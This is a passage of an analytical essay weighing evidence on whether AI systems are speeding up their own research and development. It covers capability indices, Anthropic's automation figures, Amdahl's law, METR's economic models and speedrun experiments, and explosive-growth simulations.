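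Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, is less tied to the length of tasks. Epoch found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. Between August 2025 and September 2026 it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The speed-up came before AI systems did much AI research, and the pace has hardly changed since they started doing more, which is modest evidence against strong feedback so far. But as with chess ratings, nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

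### What the laboratories measure

AI companies can observe the feedback much more directly than outsiders can. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how people first wrote all the code, then got short pieces of it from chatbots, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. It says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. This doesn't mean Claude did 80% of the research, since someone still had to decide what the code should do and whether the result was good.

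In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model may judge a similar model's work too generously, and the company has commercial reasons to want an impressive figure. Outside researchers could address most of these concerns by checking a random sample of the same work.

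In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September, Anthropic says it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This finding doesn't count against the feedback claim, because AI did only about a quarter of the work, which is too little to double the pace. By Amdahl's law, if AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

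| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The finding is almost no evidence either way for now, but the same measurement will become a good test as the share rises. Suppose Anthropic one day reports a share of 80% and still finds no doubling, with as many people and computers as before. Defenders of the feedback claim would then have to explain why a possible fivefold gain did not appear.

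The writer Ramez Naam is unconvinced by the evidence so far. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models have improved on many other tests. These results are more relevant to the feedback claim than most test scores because the tasks resemble the work that is supposed to speed up. However, the tasks come from a single company, and scores on a hard test can stay low for some time before they rise. A steady rise would undermine Naam's skepticism, but if successive models remain flat on such tasks while improving at everything else, the feedback claim will be hard to defend.

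### Nine per cent and fifteen per cent

Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR try to turn such observations into one number. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the increase in effort that comes from more capable AI, and the increase in capability that comes from better software. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

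Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with Epoch AI's index. By their rough estimate, AI has to make research about 15% more productive with each unit of progress to keep up the pace, because each unit is harder to achieve than the last. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been around 9%, although they think it has been growing. This result is evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, but it leaves open whether one will.

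The 9% figure is also less reliable than it looks because it comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports can be badly wrong. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to time people instead of asking them. If a unit is one point on the index, a gain of 9% per point also compounds to about a fourfold rise in research productivity over 17 points, yet Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace. Both can be true if research became harder or had to wait for experiments, but they would be easier to reconcile if engineers were overestimating the help they get.

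Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR's note on the paper. They see reasons to expect the feedback to fizzle out but find none of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper describes two ways in which researchers could mistake a temporary spurt for an explosion. In one, AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each using one unit of computation, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for the second. The total falls from two units to about one and can fall no further, however much the AI improves. In the other, AI becomes much better at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and writing efficient code, but not at most of what the economy needs. AI research might then speed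 up while Nordhaus's measures hardly changed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how much further improvement each improvement in AI leads to in the next development cycle, much as doctors track how many people each patient infects. If the number is 0.6, an improvement of 1 unit leads to 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. AI is improving itself in this case, but the effect dies out. If the number is above 1, the effect keeps growing. According to the paper, a system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while the number is below 1. The speed of progress, which is what most people look at, is therefore a poor test of feedback on its own.

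### Six years, or mid-2028

Some of the boldest recent figures are about what would follow from automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economic feedback loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

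The six years in the simulation start when software research is fully automated, which nobody has achieved, so the simulation doesn't forecast a Singularity in 2032 or any other particular year. It predicts that growth should rise noticeably within a few years of full automation, which people could check if that automation happens. If growth didn't rise, that would count against the model and the strong form of the feedback claim.

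More than twenty researchers have given a tentative date for part of the condition. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind present AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote in a September 2026 paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months. METR's trend gives a similar date with a doubling every four months, but the agreement adds little if both estimates come from the same data. If AI hasn't automated such projects by mid-2028, that won't refute such a hedged claim, but it will weaken the case for dates around 2030, most of which require AI to be doing long research projects well before then.

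### Holding the computers fixed

To separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra spending, researchers could hold staff and computing power constant, have each new model take over the research in turn, and measure how long each improvement takes.

METR has tested, on a small scale, how much AI models can improve AI training. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, which costs around $2,400 at $150 an hour. Much of that time goes on ideas that don't work. METR then gave six AI models the highly improved version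 from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing each, and they made only small contributions.

Starting from a highly improved version matters because the models could otherwise score well by rediscovering what people had already found. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent with a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches will fill baskets quickly at first and then stop, so its first morning's count is a poor guide to its total for the season. In this comparison, new models are reaching higher branches if they keep finding improvements in the speedrun after older ones have run out, and at a lower cost than people. If every new model stops at about the same place, that counts against the feedback claim, at least for this kind of research.

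A small contest can't show what would happen at a large laboratory, where experiments cost millions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list figures that companies could publish without revealing much. They ask how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could subtract the effect of extra spending from the growth in efficiency and see how much growth remained.

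It would take several years of figures to tell whether growth is explosive. In the worked example, the first doubling of software takes about 16 months if *r* is 1.2 and 17 months if it is 0.86, a difference too small to notice. The fifth doubling takes 12 months if *r* is 1.2, the explosive case, and 23 months if it is 0.86. If AI were doing nearly all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and each doubling still took longer than the one before, the feedback claim would have failed the most direct test proposed so far.
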